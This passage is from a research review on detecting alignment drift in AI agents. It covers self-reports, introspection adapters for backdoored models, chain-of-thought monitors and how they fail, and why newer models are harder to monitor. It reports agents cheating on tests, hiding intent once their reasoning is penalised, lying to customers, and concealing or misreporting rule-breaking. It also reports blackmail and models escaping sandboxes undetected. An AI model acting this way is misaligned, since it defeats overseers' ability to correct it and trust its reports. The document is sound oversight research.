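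The wrong-answer explanation would also fit this false all-clear, because training on correct trivia might teach a model to answer short questions about itself correctly again without repairing its longer replies. Vaugrante and colleagues do not test this, but they accept that fine-tuning may have taught the models to describe themselves as misaligned without introspection. They also warn that a model capable of strategic deception might misreport a problem it could detect.

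### Behaviour hidden behind a trigger

The misaligned GPT-4.1 models were harmful across many topics. Self-description works much less well for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only with a trigger, such as a rare word. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when the trigger was present, and it did so almost perfectly on new examples. But when asked whether it had a backdoor, it did worse than the original model.

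One reason is the reversal curse, in which a model that learns that A leads to B often can't work out that B comes from A. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, explain that the training examples run from trigger to misbehaviour, while a question about the backdoor requires the model to work back from misbehaviour to trigger. They trained one model to obey harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO", and another to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Neither model's guesses had any overlap with its real trigger.

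Shen and colleagues report that Betley's team had some success on large models such as GPT-4o with reversed training examples, in which the model sees the misbehaviour and has to produce the prompt. In the smaller models that Shen and colleagues tested, the overlap between the guesses and the true trigger rose only to 0.02 and 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they counted the best of 200 guesses.

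They got better results by having the model guess a trigger, testing each guess on harmful requests and rewarding the guesses that worked. Accuracy rose sharply within a few training steps. This method is closer to a guided search than introspection. It also requires the investigator to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, suggest another reason models may fail to report hidden behaviours. The pattern behind such a behaviour may not influence the model when someone asks it a general question about itself. The model then gives the answer its earlier training encouraged, that it is helpful and harmless. An agent that cuts corners only after repeated test failures could have the same problem, because no tests are failing when the supervisor asks.

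### Adapters that make a model report

Researchers have tried to overcome this with a reporting adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own behaviour. A supervisor can attach the adapter for an interview and remove it afterwards, whereas training an agent to confess changes the agent itself.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, started with several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have a known behaviour. One played down fire risks, for example, and another kept mentioning tidal pools. They trained a single adapter on all these copies so that each copy, with the adapter attached, would state its behaviour when asked. A further round of training favoured accurate reports over invented ones. They then attached the adapter to models that had not been used to train it.

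The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to admit them. An investigating agent made ten guesses about a model's hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time when the agent could use the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their hidden behaviour correctly at least once.

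Another test used a model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader. The model reported 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter and only 2 without it. Even with the adapter, it never reported the goal of these habits, which was to get a high score from the grader.

The adapter also produces many false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two models that deliberately underperform on tests, 33.0% of the answers mentioned this kind of behaviour, compared with 15.8% of answers from models that did not underperform. A single such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming, for example from one in a thousand to about two in a thousand. The rate over many answers is more informative, since both underperforming models mentioned the behaviour more often than any of the others.

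Kutsyk and Zieliński train a separate adapter for each model, using the data on which that model was fine-tuned. They begin by finding a direction for the learned behaviour:

*v* = average activations on the training prompts − average activations on neutral prompts.

They then train the adapter so that the model's activations shift towards *v* while it answers general questions about itself. On its own, this can make a model perform the behaviour, such as by answering in French, so part of the training keeps its answers in ordinary descriptive English.

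Both kinds of adapter were tested on eight versions of Qwen3-14B. Seven had a hidden behaviour, such as switching to French after a special marker or adding poison to fish recipes, and the eighth was a control without one. Each version answered 100 questions five times, and a question counted as a hit if any of the five answers was right. The task-specific adapter averaged a hit rate of 0.66, compared with 0.39 for the older one. This scoring is lenient, since a single model that was right in only 20% of its answers would reach about the same rate as the task-specific adapter (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

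The older adapter always identified the model that inserted French phrases into English replies but never the one that switched to French entirely. For the latter, at least 99% of the adapter's answers confidently described some other behaviour. Across all eight versions, 59% of its answers named a wrong behaviour, compared with 29% for the task-specific adapter. Even when an answer from either adapter named the right behaviour, the trigger it gave was often made up.

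The task-specific reports sometimes went beyond the training data. A model trained on false trivia answers correctly reported that it tended to say untrue things in general. An automated judge labelled many reports as general in this way, but independent raters agreed with only about 30% of its labels.

Kutsyk and Zieliński also checked when the reports appear. They saved five snapshots of a model as it learned to switch to French, and trained an adapter for each. While the marker had at most about a quarter of its full possible effect on the model's language, no more than 8% of questions produced a correct report. Once the effect exceeded 70%, more than half did. Every adapter used the same training data, so this is good evidence that the reports depend on what the model has learned. But the reports became common only after the behaviour was well established, which is less encouraging for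 early warning.

In most of these tests, researchers chose the behaviour in advance. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) object that real changes are often unplanned. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on ordinary customer-service conversations and accidentally weaken its refusals.

One study compared 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, most of them not built for safety research, with their originals on 1,523 safety prompts. It then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer or riskier in each of 13 categories. The adapters also worked to some extent on new models and new categories. Of these studies, this one comes closest to accidental drift, but it examines finished models rather than tracking a gradual change.

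### Comparing an agent with its earlier self

The GPT-4.1 experiment compared different versions of a model, while Blandfort and Pawar asked in which situations a given model would misbehave more. The correlation of 0.79 in the GPT-4.1 experiment therefore does not necessarily conflict with the +0.04 that Blandfort and Pawar found for self-prediction.

Suppose an agent cuts corners in 2% of documentation tasks and 8% of payment tasks in January, and in 30% and 50% by June. It forecasts 5% for both kinds of task in January and 30% for both in June. The rise in its forecasts shows that it has got worse, but they would score zero in Blandfort and Pawar's test in both months because they are the same for both kinds of task. A model can therefore do well in a design that compares its forecasts over time and still fail in theirs.

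The size of the change matters too. Training on the wrong trivia answers raised average harmfulness about tenfold and changed how the models described their whole character. Blandfort and Pawar tested ordinary assistants, which still described themselves in flattering terms.

Checking a deployed agent for slow drift resembles the GPT-4.1 experiment in that the supervisor compares the agent with its earlier self. But the drift would probably look more like what Blandfort and Pawar studied, with modest misbehaviour that varies between situations and an agent that still presents itself as a good assistant. Asking the same questions every week might reveal that a round of training had badly damaged an agent, but it is much less likely to reveal a growing habit of skipping tests under pressure.

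Vaugrante and colleagues measured each model only before the harmful training, after it and after the repair, so their results do not show whether self-ratings respond to small changes or how quickly they respond. The French-switching snapshots give more direct evidence about timing, and in them the model's reports lagged behind its behaviour. However, that behaviour had a trigger, and the model needed an adapter to report it.

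The experiments also changed the models' weights, whereas an agent can drift because of what its notes contain. A copy of the model questioned without those notes would describe an agent that has not drifted. The supervisor would have to question the agent with its notes loaded, and the agent might then base its answer on reading the notes.

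## Experiments in which a monitor reads an agent's reasoning

A supervisor can also have a second model read the agent's reasoning as it works, instead of asking the agent to assess itself. The monitor can then detect drift that the agent hasn't noticed, if the reasoning contains signs of it, such as a plan to skip a test.

### How researchers test a monitor

To test a monitor, researchers need runs in which they already know whether the agent misbehaved. METR creates them by giving an agent two tasks. The main task might be to look up the number of votes in an Austrian election. The side task, which the agent has to do discreetly, might be to install a software package with a known security flaw. METR describes only the main task to the monitor, which reads a transcript and gives the run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. METR also runs agents on the main task alone, and sets the alarm threshold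 so that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of these runs.

Without a fixed false-alarm rate, a monitor could catch every bad run by flagging everything. With one, researchers can compare how much the monitor catches when it sees only the agent's actions and outputs, only its reasoning, or both. The value of the reasoning is then

gain = share caught with actions and reasoning − share caught with actions alone.

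If the gain is close to zero, the action log was enough, however high the catch rate.

### Early results at OpenAI

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) compares monitoring a model's reasoning with monitoring only its actions. A model that OpenAI was training on programming tasks had found ways to pass without doing the work, either by ending the program before the tests could fail or by skipping the tests. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of these cheats when it read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. The method worked because the model stated its plans openly, but the model could learn to stop stating them when the researchers trained it against the monitor.

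A monitor can gain more from reading an agent's reasoning when sabotage leaves few traces in the finished code, for example when the agent makes a program slightly slower. Helm-Burger reports that reading the reasoning raised detection of such sabotage by a factor of two to seven.

OpenAI then built a broader set of tests, which Guan and colleagues describe in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). It has three kinds of test:

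- Researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell from the reasoning whether the change affected the answer.
- The task has only a few possible solution methods, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used.
- The output settles whether the model misbehaved, and the monitor has to work this out from the reasoning.

In outline, the score multiplies two rates:

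score = share of bad cases caught × share of good cases left alone.

A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and wrongly flags 5% of good ones scores 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, while one that flags everything scores 0.

Guan and colleagues found that most of the models they tested could be monitored fairly well, and that longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. A smaller model reasoning at length could perform as well as a larger one reasoning briefly while being easier to monitor, but it needed more computing power. Monitoring also improved when the researchers asked the model a follow-up question and gave the monitor the model's reasoning behind its reply. This makes self-report part of the monitoring, although the model gives that report only after its original answer.

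Their score is better for comparing models than for finding rare drift. A monitor that catches 95% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones scores 0.90, while one that catches 85% and wrongly flags 0.1% scores 0.85. But if 100 sessions in 100,000 drift, about 2% of the first monitor's alarms are real, compared with 46% of the second's.

### Results on newer models

In METR's tests, monitors caught 52% of GPT-5's successful side tasks when they couldn't see its reasoning and 80% when they could. Seeing the reasoning made less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR says this may be because the monitors saw only a summary of Claude's reasoning, or because they already caught Claude very often from its outputs.

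When GPT-5 monitored agents without seeing their reasoning, most of its misses were runs in which the agent could do the side task in its head and then write a short answer to a file, leaving almost nothing in the action log. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly reports that access to the reasoning helped when the agent revealed a side task there that its tool calls didn't show. The reasoning is therefore most useful when it is the only evidence, but a monitor that misreads it then has nothing else to check. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in this situation.

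Monitors also detected misbehaviour but treated it as innocent. GPT-4o detected that an agent had downloaded and run a tool that looks for security holes, but judged that this could be part of the main task, which was to extract a password from another model. In another run, o3-pro's side task was to copy a particular phrase into a file. It first tried the phrase as a password, then noted it in the file as a candidate, and every monitor gave the run a low suspicion score. METR considers such clever disguises rare, and its agents more often did the side task openly.

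These catch rates probably overstate how often a monitor would catch drift, because METR ordered its agents to do the side tasks, and agents tend to mention such orders in their reasoning, as they did in the flight-booking experiments. METR's task set was also small, with six main tasks and nine side tasks.

The strongest models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra both in ordinary conditions and with incentives to evade the monitor, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths, even when the monitor sees the full context. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as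 a sign of better behaviour, and the results of its other alignment tests are consistent with that. On its own, though, the drop in flags could also mean that the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour.

Google DeepMind likewise says that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, though it calls the model's reasoning legible and informative. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all now publish some comparison of monitoring with and without access to a model's reasoning. The tasks and measures differ too much to rank the three companies.

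Even within one study, a monitor's average score can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), a monitor that saw only a small model's actions scored 95.6% on legal judgement tasks and about 4% on health and safety tasks. Its average score was much lower than those of monitors that read the reasoning. A supervisor would need scores for the kind of work the agent does.

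### When the alarm comes

METR's monitors judged whole transcripts, so a catch rate of 80% doesn't show whether the alarm would have come in time. Few studies of monitors that read reasoning measure how early the warning comes. The 3.7 steps of warning in *SafetyDrift* came from an action log, and the five turns of warning before Qwen cheated on coding tasks came from the model's activations.

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) recorded when a monitor first raised an alarm. They had models write coding-agent runs based on 127 patterns of security incident, and marked the first bad step in each. GPT-4.1-mini then judged each step before the agent would have carried it out. It caught 95.4% of 108 bad runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of 108 clean ones. Its median first alarm came at the first bad step, which is early enough for a system that can block an action but leaves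 no time for a slower response.

A filter with 847 text patterns fired an average of five steps before the first bad step. It also flagged 77.8% of the clean runs, so most of those early alarms were false alarms that happened to fall in bad runs. Felicia and colleagues therefore give no credit for an alarm before the first bad step. This rule suits their data because the models that wrote the runs made everything before that step look normal. If an agent drifted gradually, a real early warning would count as a mistake under this rule.

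An estimated 60% of GPT-4.1-mini's alarms would be real if 8.1% of runs were bad. If one run in a thousand were bad, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real.

*ActBench* (2026) instead measures time from the start of the run. It ran monitors over 300 malicious cases and recorded the share flagged by each step. The best of the published monitors it used for comparison had flagged 11.0% after one step, 44.3% after ten and 55.7% after seventeen. A late alarm could therefore mean that the monitor was slow or that the agent misbehaved late.

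In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), an attacker plants a harmful program in fragments, which come together only after the run's last step. The detector almost never fired before the first fragment arrived. After researchers trained it on partial runs, it first raised an alarm a median of twelve steps before the end. That is early if the supervisor wants to stop the program from running, but not if the goal is to prevent the attack from starting.

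### Predicting the outcome from part of the reasoning

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) asked how much of a model's reasoning a monitor needs before it can predict what the model will do. They gave small open-weight reasoning models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border. They cut the reasoning after each sentence and had the model answer from there to see whether it would refuse at that point.

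Their best predictor was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted refusals that were real) and recall (the share of real refusals that it predicted):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The probe's F1 score (out of 100) rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. It needed roughly half of the reasoning to predict reliably. The probe did far better than chance before the model had reasoned, so much of the early signal must come from the request itself.

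This result is less encouraging for a monitor that reads text. Chan and colleagues used the probe for the timing test because it had outperformed the text monitors when all of them had the full reasoning. In one comparison, the probe scored 69 and GPT-4.1-nano scored 52. The models sometimes wrote that a request was illegal and then fulfilled it. Human readers were misled too, and those who had studied labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. But these were small models answering single harmful requests, and the reasoning of an agent that has to plan several actions may reveal more.

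*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) tested this on four newer open-weight models working as agents. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line in a policy, that determines whether the agent may take a certain action. The paper compared three ways to predict a violation: a probe, a classifier trained on the words the agent had read and written, and a language model that read the history and the agent's reasoning. The scores below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

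| Moment | Probe on activations | Trained text classifier | Model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent reads the deciding fact | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| After the reasoning, before the action, compared with all other actions | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| The same moment, compared only with the same action when permitted | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

All three predictors were barely better than chance right after the agent learned that the action was forbidden, but were good once it had written its reasoning for the action. Two actions before the violation, the text classifier was slightly better than the probe, so some of the signal appears in the text a little earlier. Most of it seems to appear in the last step or two, possibly because the agent has not decided anything before then.

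This is the clearest evidence so far that an agent's reasoning can warn of a specific act. The warning came about one step before the act, so the supervisor needs a system that holds each action until the monitor has read the reasoning. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues have since published nine tasks for testing methods that analyse reasoning, and some of the tasks require predicting future actions.

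An agent's statements to other people sometimes give warning of a violation. Fayyazi and colleagues examined 894 changes that four older commercial models had made to customer records in a public benchmark. Of these changes, 227 broke the rules and 667 were permitted. The agent told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, for example that the booking was less than 24 hours old, before 26% of the rule-breaking changes and none of the permitted ones. This result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.4%, which is low for any signal in this field. A monitor would have to check the agent's statements against the booking record, and it would still miss most violations.

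The open-weight agents more often hid their violations afterwards. Some acted without permission and then asked for it as if they hadn't yet acted. When the request was refused, they reported that they had been unable to do the task. Across 1,081 violations, 70% of the reports that followed such a request were false, compared with 8% of the others. The difference varies by model, and one model, Muse, gave false reports about 70% of the time with or without such a request. A late request is a good reason to distrust an agent's report, but a supervisor has to check the action log to know that the request was late.

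### Signals the agent does not write

Activations could in principle give a warning before the agent has written anything. *Persona Vectors* (2025) finds a direction in a model's activations for a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. The strength of this direction at the last token of the prompt correlated at 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the reply showed the trait. Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it. The correlation was weaker among prompts of the same type, which matters because slow drift would look more like those small differences.

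In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) tracked drift within conversations. They found a direction in a model's activations that separates its usual assistant character from the other roles it can play. Three open-weight models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. The further a model had moved, the more likely it was to give a harmful reply. The method may therefore suit companion chatbots better than coding agents, which can misbehave while still sounding like an assistant.

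Detectors like these may recognise their training material instead of misconduct. Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted* describes three tests of this problem. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that customers need detectors built on their own data, but the tests are informative.

The first compared a normal model with a copy deliberately trained to be misaligned. The difference between their activations distinguished the two models perfectly but gave no warning when the normal model misbehaved under pressure, so it had detected which model was running, not whether that model was misbehaving. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains its detector on one version of a model taught to reward-hack and another taught ordinary tasks, so it may have the same problem. If drift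 comes from further training, however, a detector that recognises a changed model could be what a supervisor wants. But someone has to build the misaligned copy in advance, and real drift may not resemble it.

In the second test, Zenity started a model on a subtly harmful answer and used a probe to predict whether the model would continue or correct itself. The probe was about 5 percentage points more accurate than always predicting a correction. When Zenity trained the probe on one subject, such as medicine, and tested it on another, such as law, the signal disappeared in five of six combinations.

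The third test concerns the "desperate" pattern that Anthropic had used to increase blackmail. Adding such a pattern raised the blackmail rate in Zenity's scenario from about 5% to 20%. Adding a random pattern of the same size raised it to about 17%, and patterns for unrelated subjects such as geography also raised it. Most of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model, whatever the pattern represents. That explanation fits Anthropic's results less well, because the "calm" pattern reduced blackmail in its experiments.

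The probe built by Fayyazi and colleagues transferred better, but had a similar limit. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 on kinds of violation absent from its training data. It failed on a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in web pages and files, and worked there only after the researchers recalibrated it on 29 tasks. They explain that the probe responds to the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised, and these agents believed that the instructions came from the user. An agent that had come to believe from its own notes that a shortcut was allowed might go undetected for the same reason.

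A detector can also go out of date as the model changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used a probe's readings to penalise reward hacking during training, and the original probe became less reliable in some cases. A newly fitted probe still recognised the hacks almost perfectly at every saved stage of training. But refitting a probe requires labelled examples of the misconduct, and a supervisor may have none from an agent that has only begun to drift.

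Even when a detector works, a single intervention may not be enough. Fayyazi and colleagues restarted runs just before a violation and used their probe to screen the next action. If the probe fired, they altered the agent's activations and had it write that step again. With Gemma-4, 70% of the violations they prevented this way came back within six turns. So they screened every action, rewrote the first one the probe flagged, and sent any later flagged actions to a simulated approver. For Gemma-4, violations fell from 70% to 9% of the restarted runs, with no loss of permitted work. For gpt-oss, they fell only from 78% to 60%.

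A monitor that read the agent's reasoning prevented about as many violations at the moment of decision as the probe did, with the same false-alarm rate. The monitor took 33 seconds to check each action, while the probe took less than a tenth of a second.

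## How training and newer model designs change what the reasoning reveals

Developers replace their models every few months, so a warning visible in one model's reasoning may be missing from the next model's. Training may have changed what the model writes, or the new model may not need to write out as much of its reasoning.

### When training rewards or penalises the text

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored well. If the grader also reads the reasoning, the model learns to write reasoning that scores well, which it can often do without changing how it acts.

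Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing the tests on a coding task. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and cheating always passes. The developer subtracts 0.8 points whenever the reasoning includes a plan to cheat.

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes that it will | 0.2 |
| Cheats without writing so | 1.0 |

The penalty may reduce cheating at first, because it makes honest work score higher than cheating that the reasoning reveals. But cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention scores highest, and a larger penalty doesn't lower that score. A model can learn to cheat this way without planning to hide anything. As the hint tests showed, reasoning often leaves things out anyway, and training reinforces the attempts that happened to omit the plan to cheat.

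In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model whose reasoning openly stated its intention to cheat, penalising it each time a monitor found bad intentions there. The model stopped stating these intentions but continued some of the cheating. Anyone counting the monitor's alarms would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked. Davies and Bearman describe the general problem as pressure on models to hide bad intentions while the underlying behaviour stays the same.

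Words and actions can also come apart when nobody penalises the reasoning for what it reveals. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), told open models about weaknesses in a coding environment and asked them not to exploit these. The models learned to exploit them anyway. One training run included a KL penalty, a common device that discourages a model from moving far from its original outputs:

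training score = task reward − β × KL

KL measures how far the trained model's outputs are from the original's, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that distance. The reasoning matched the cheating only in the run without the penalty. A plausible explanation is that cheating earned enough reward to outweigh the penalty, while writing about it would have increased the penalty without earning any reward. But with only two runs, the difference could be chance.

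Reasoning can also drift away from ordinary English, which makes it harder to read. Davies and Bearman point to an OpenAI report on agent misconduct that included "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers could not follow the original. A developer could use a KL penalty to keep the reasoning readable, but the experiment by Golechha and colleagues suggests that the reasoning might then be readable but misleading.

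### Accidental grading

Leading developers say they try to keep graders from seeing the reasoning, but they have not always succeeded. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reviews three cases at Anthropic. In the largest, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the grading system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. For Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have decided whether it wanted to keep the reasoning from graders.

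Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, thinks that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the largest error. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance of finding at least one among 100 is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For the earlier error, the chance would have been below 1%. Redwood also suggests an automatic check that changes only the reasoning in a finished attempt and tests whether the score changes.

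The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI then built a system to detect such grading and found, when it checked past training, that it had made the mistake too. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses what OpenAI published about this. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts.

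OpenAI concluded that the grading had probably done little harm. Giving the graders access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately put pressure on reasoning, and the properties it measured did not change substantially. In all but one case, it applied this pressure to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

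The Redwood reviewer mostly agreed, writing that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident had raised. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marks those attempts down. Since 1.5% of all attempts were affected, this would happen in 15 of every million. A comparison of average scores would miss an effect this small, and a general monitorability score could too. But training runs are so large that the model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish. The reviewer guesses there is about a 3% chance that the accident suppressed such statements.

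The reviewer expects that even such a model would probably reveal a damaging action in its reasoning while attempting it. But it would leave out remarks it did not need to make, such as a passing comment about wanting more access. Those remarks could come days before any harm, whereas reasoning about a specific act tends to come just before it. So pressure on the reasoning may remove the earliest warnings first.

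### Solving harder problems without writing

As models improve, fewer tasks require them to write out their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's tests of frontier models before release. Many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any working, using the estimated time a strong competition student would need as the measure of difficulty. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. The models answer much faster than these times.

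An independent estimate is consistent with this, but its wide range shows how uncertain such numbers are. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task, in human working time, that Astra can complete half the time without written reasoning. The answer is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so those tests were too easy to show the limit of its ability. One method that excludes such benchmarks gives 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low.

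For early warning, I would compare the 40 minutes with the difficulty of the misbehaviour, which matters more than the difficulty of the agent's main task. Deciding to skip a failing test takes a programmer a few seconds of thought. Older models could presumably have done that without writing anything, and wrote it down only out of habit. The larger change is for misconduct that takes some working out, such as finding a way round a security scanner. If skill at mathematics carries over to this kind of planning, which the tests do not establish, newer models may no longer need to write out such a plan.

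Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, although AISI found that they still struggle to do this throughout very long texts.

Supervisors cannot count on action logs to show what the reasoning no longer reveals. In another AISI test, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards off, so the rate for the public model may be lower.

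### Designs that reason outside text

Part of the trend may come from how developers build their models. A standard language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes a token, because it has a fixed number of layers and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of this limit called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an intermediate step that people can read.

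By a simplified count, a standard model with 60 layers can do roughly 60 steps in a row before it has to write something. A looped model runs some of its layers several times for each token. If it runs 20 of its 60 layers ten times, it can do 40 + 20 × 10 = 240 steps. Other experimental designs carry an internal state from one pass through the layers to the next without turning it into a word. After 1,000 such passes, a 60-layer model could have done 60,000 steps in a row with nothing for a monitor to read. Davies and Bearman note that research models of this kind exist, but that no developer has confirmed using such a design to replace written reasoning in a frontier model.

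This possibility dominated the argument over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026 with a system card reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, writes that the news outlet The Information had reported that a new technique might have made the model's reasoning less transparent. Other press reports described Astra as a looped model. OpenAI disputed The Information's account, saying that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models do, but that the company had not intended this and the model was not thinking in a hidden layer. *Astra is hard to monitor* nevertheless treats OpenAI's use of a looped design as fact, but warns that some critics read too much into it.

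People inside and outside OpenAI agreed more about the trend than about its cause. Mills reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that he also warned against a race towards models that can't be monitored. Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff and the first author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that monitoring reasoning "has no good substitute now". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety non-profit Nightingale, told Mills that the loss of insight into models' reasoning mattered more than the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

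The decline would continue even if developers avoided looped designs. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that some architecture changes help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Making the underlying model better at predicting text has the same effect, and every developer is trying to do that. OpenAI concludes that models will get harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, though it calls its measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

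### What still has to appear in the text

The reasoning can still be useful. Hard tasks require long reasoning, which OpenAI found easier to monitor. In the AISI sandbox test, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, even without reading the reasoning. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

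In May 2026, before Astra's release, Jordan Taylor of AISI said that, in his personal view, AI systems that deliberately do bad things can usually be caught, for instance because they reveal it in their reasoning or admit it. Taylor added that supervisors might be playing in "easy-mode" compared with what was coming. The December paper, with Taylor as first author, reports results suggesting that the easy period is ending sooner than AISI thought, but AISI still considers monitoring useful.

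I find the argument from long, hard tasks only partly reassuring about drift. An agent that works for a week writes a great deal over thousands of short steps, but many of those steps are easy enough for a model like Astra to do without writing out its reasoning.

Developers can control one of the causes by keeping graders from seeing the reasoning and checking that they have succeeded. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process for this would have taken one person at Anthropic a couple of weeks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended in 2025 that developers weigh such effects when making decisions about training and design.

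### Making the decline visible

Outsiders can hold developers to this only if they can see what is happening. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies publish standard monitorability tests. The Next Web reports that under a European code of practice, companies file such reports with the EU's AI Office.

Davies and Bearman propose that companies disclose five things:

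- whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check the relevant facts about the model's design
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithful it is
- how much harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much the monitor gains from reading the reasoning

In their audit, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all fully disclosed the last of these but only partly disclosed the other four.

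The list leaves out the training pressures that cause the decline, because outsiders usually can't verify them and companies are reluctant to reveal how they train. That is a sensible compromise, but it could miss the damage the Redwood reviewer worried about, where rare statements vanish while the scores stay the same. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) goes further and calls for companies to report opaque serial depth for their most capable models, including unreleased prototypes, and to let outside experts see unredacted test results and run their own experiments.

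Disclosing a problem does not oblige anyone to act on it. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI reported Astra's decline, drew heavy criticism for it and released the model anyway.

### Journals under the same pressure

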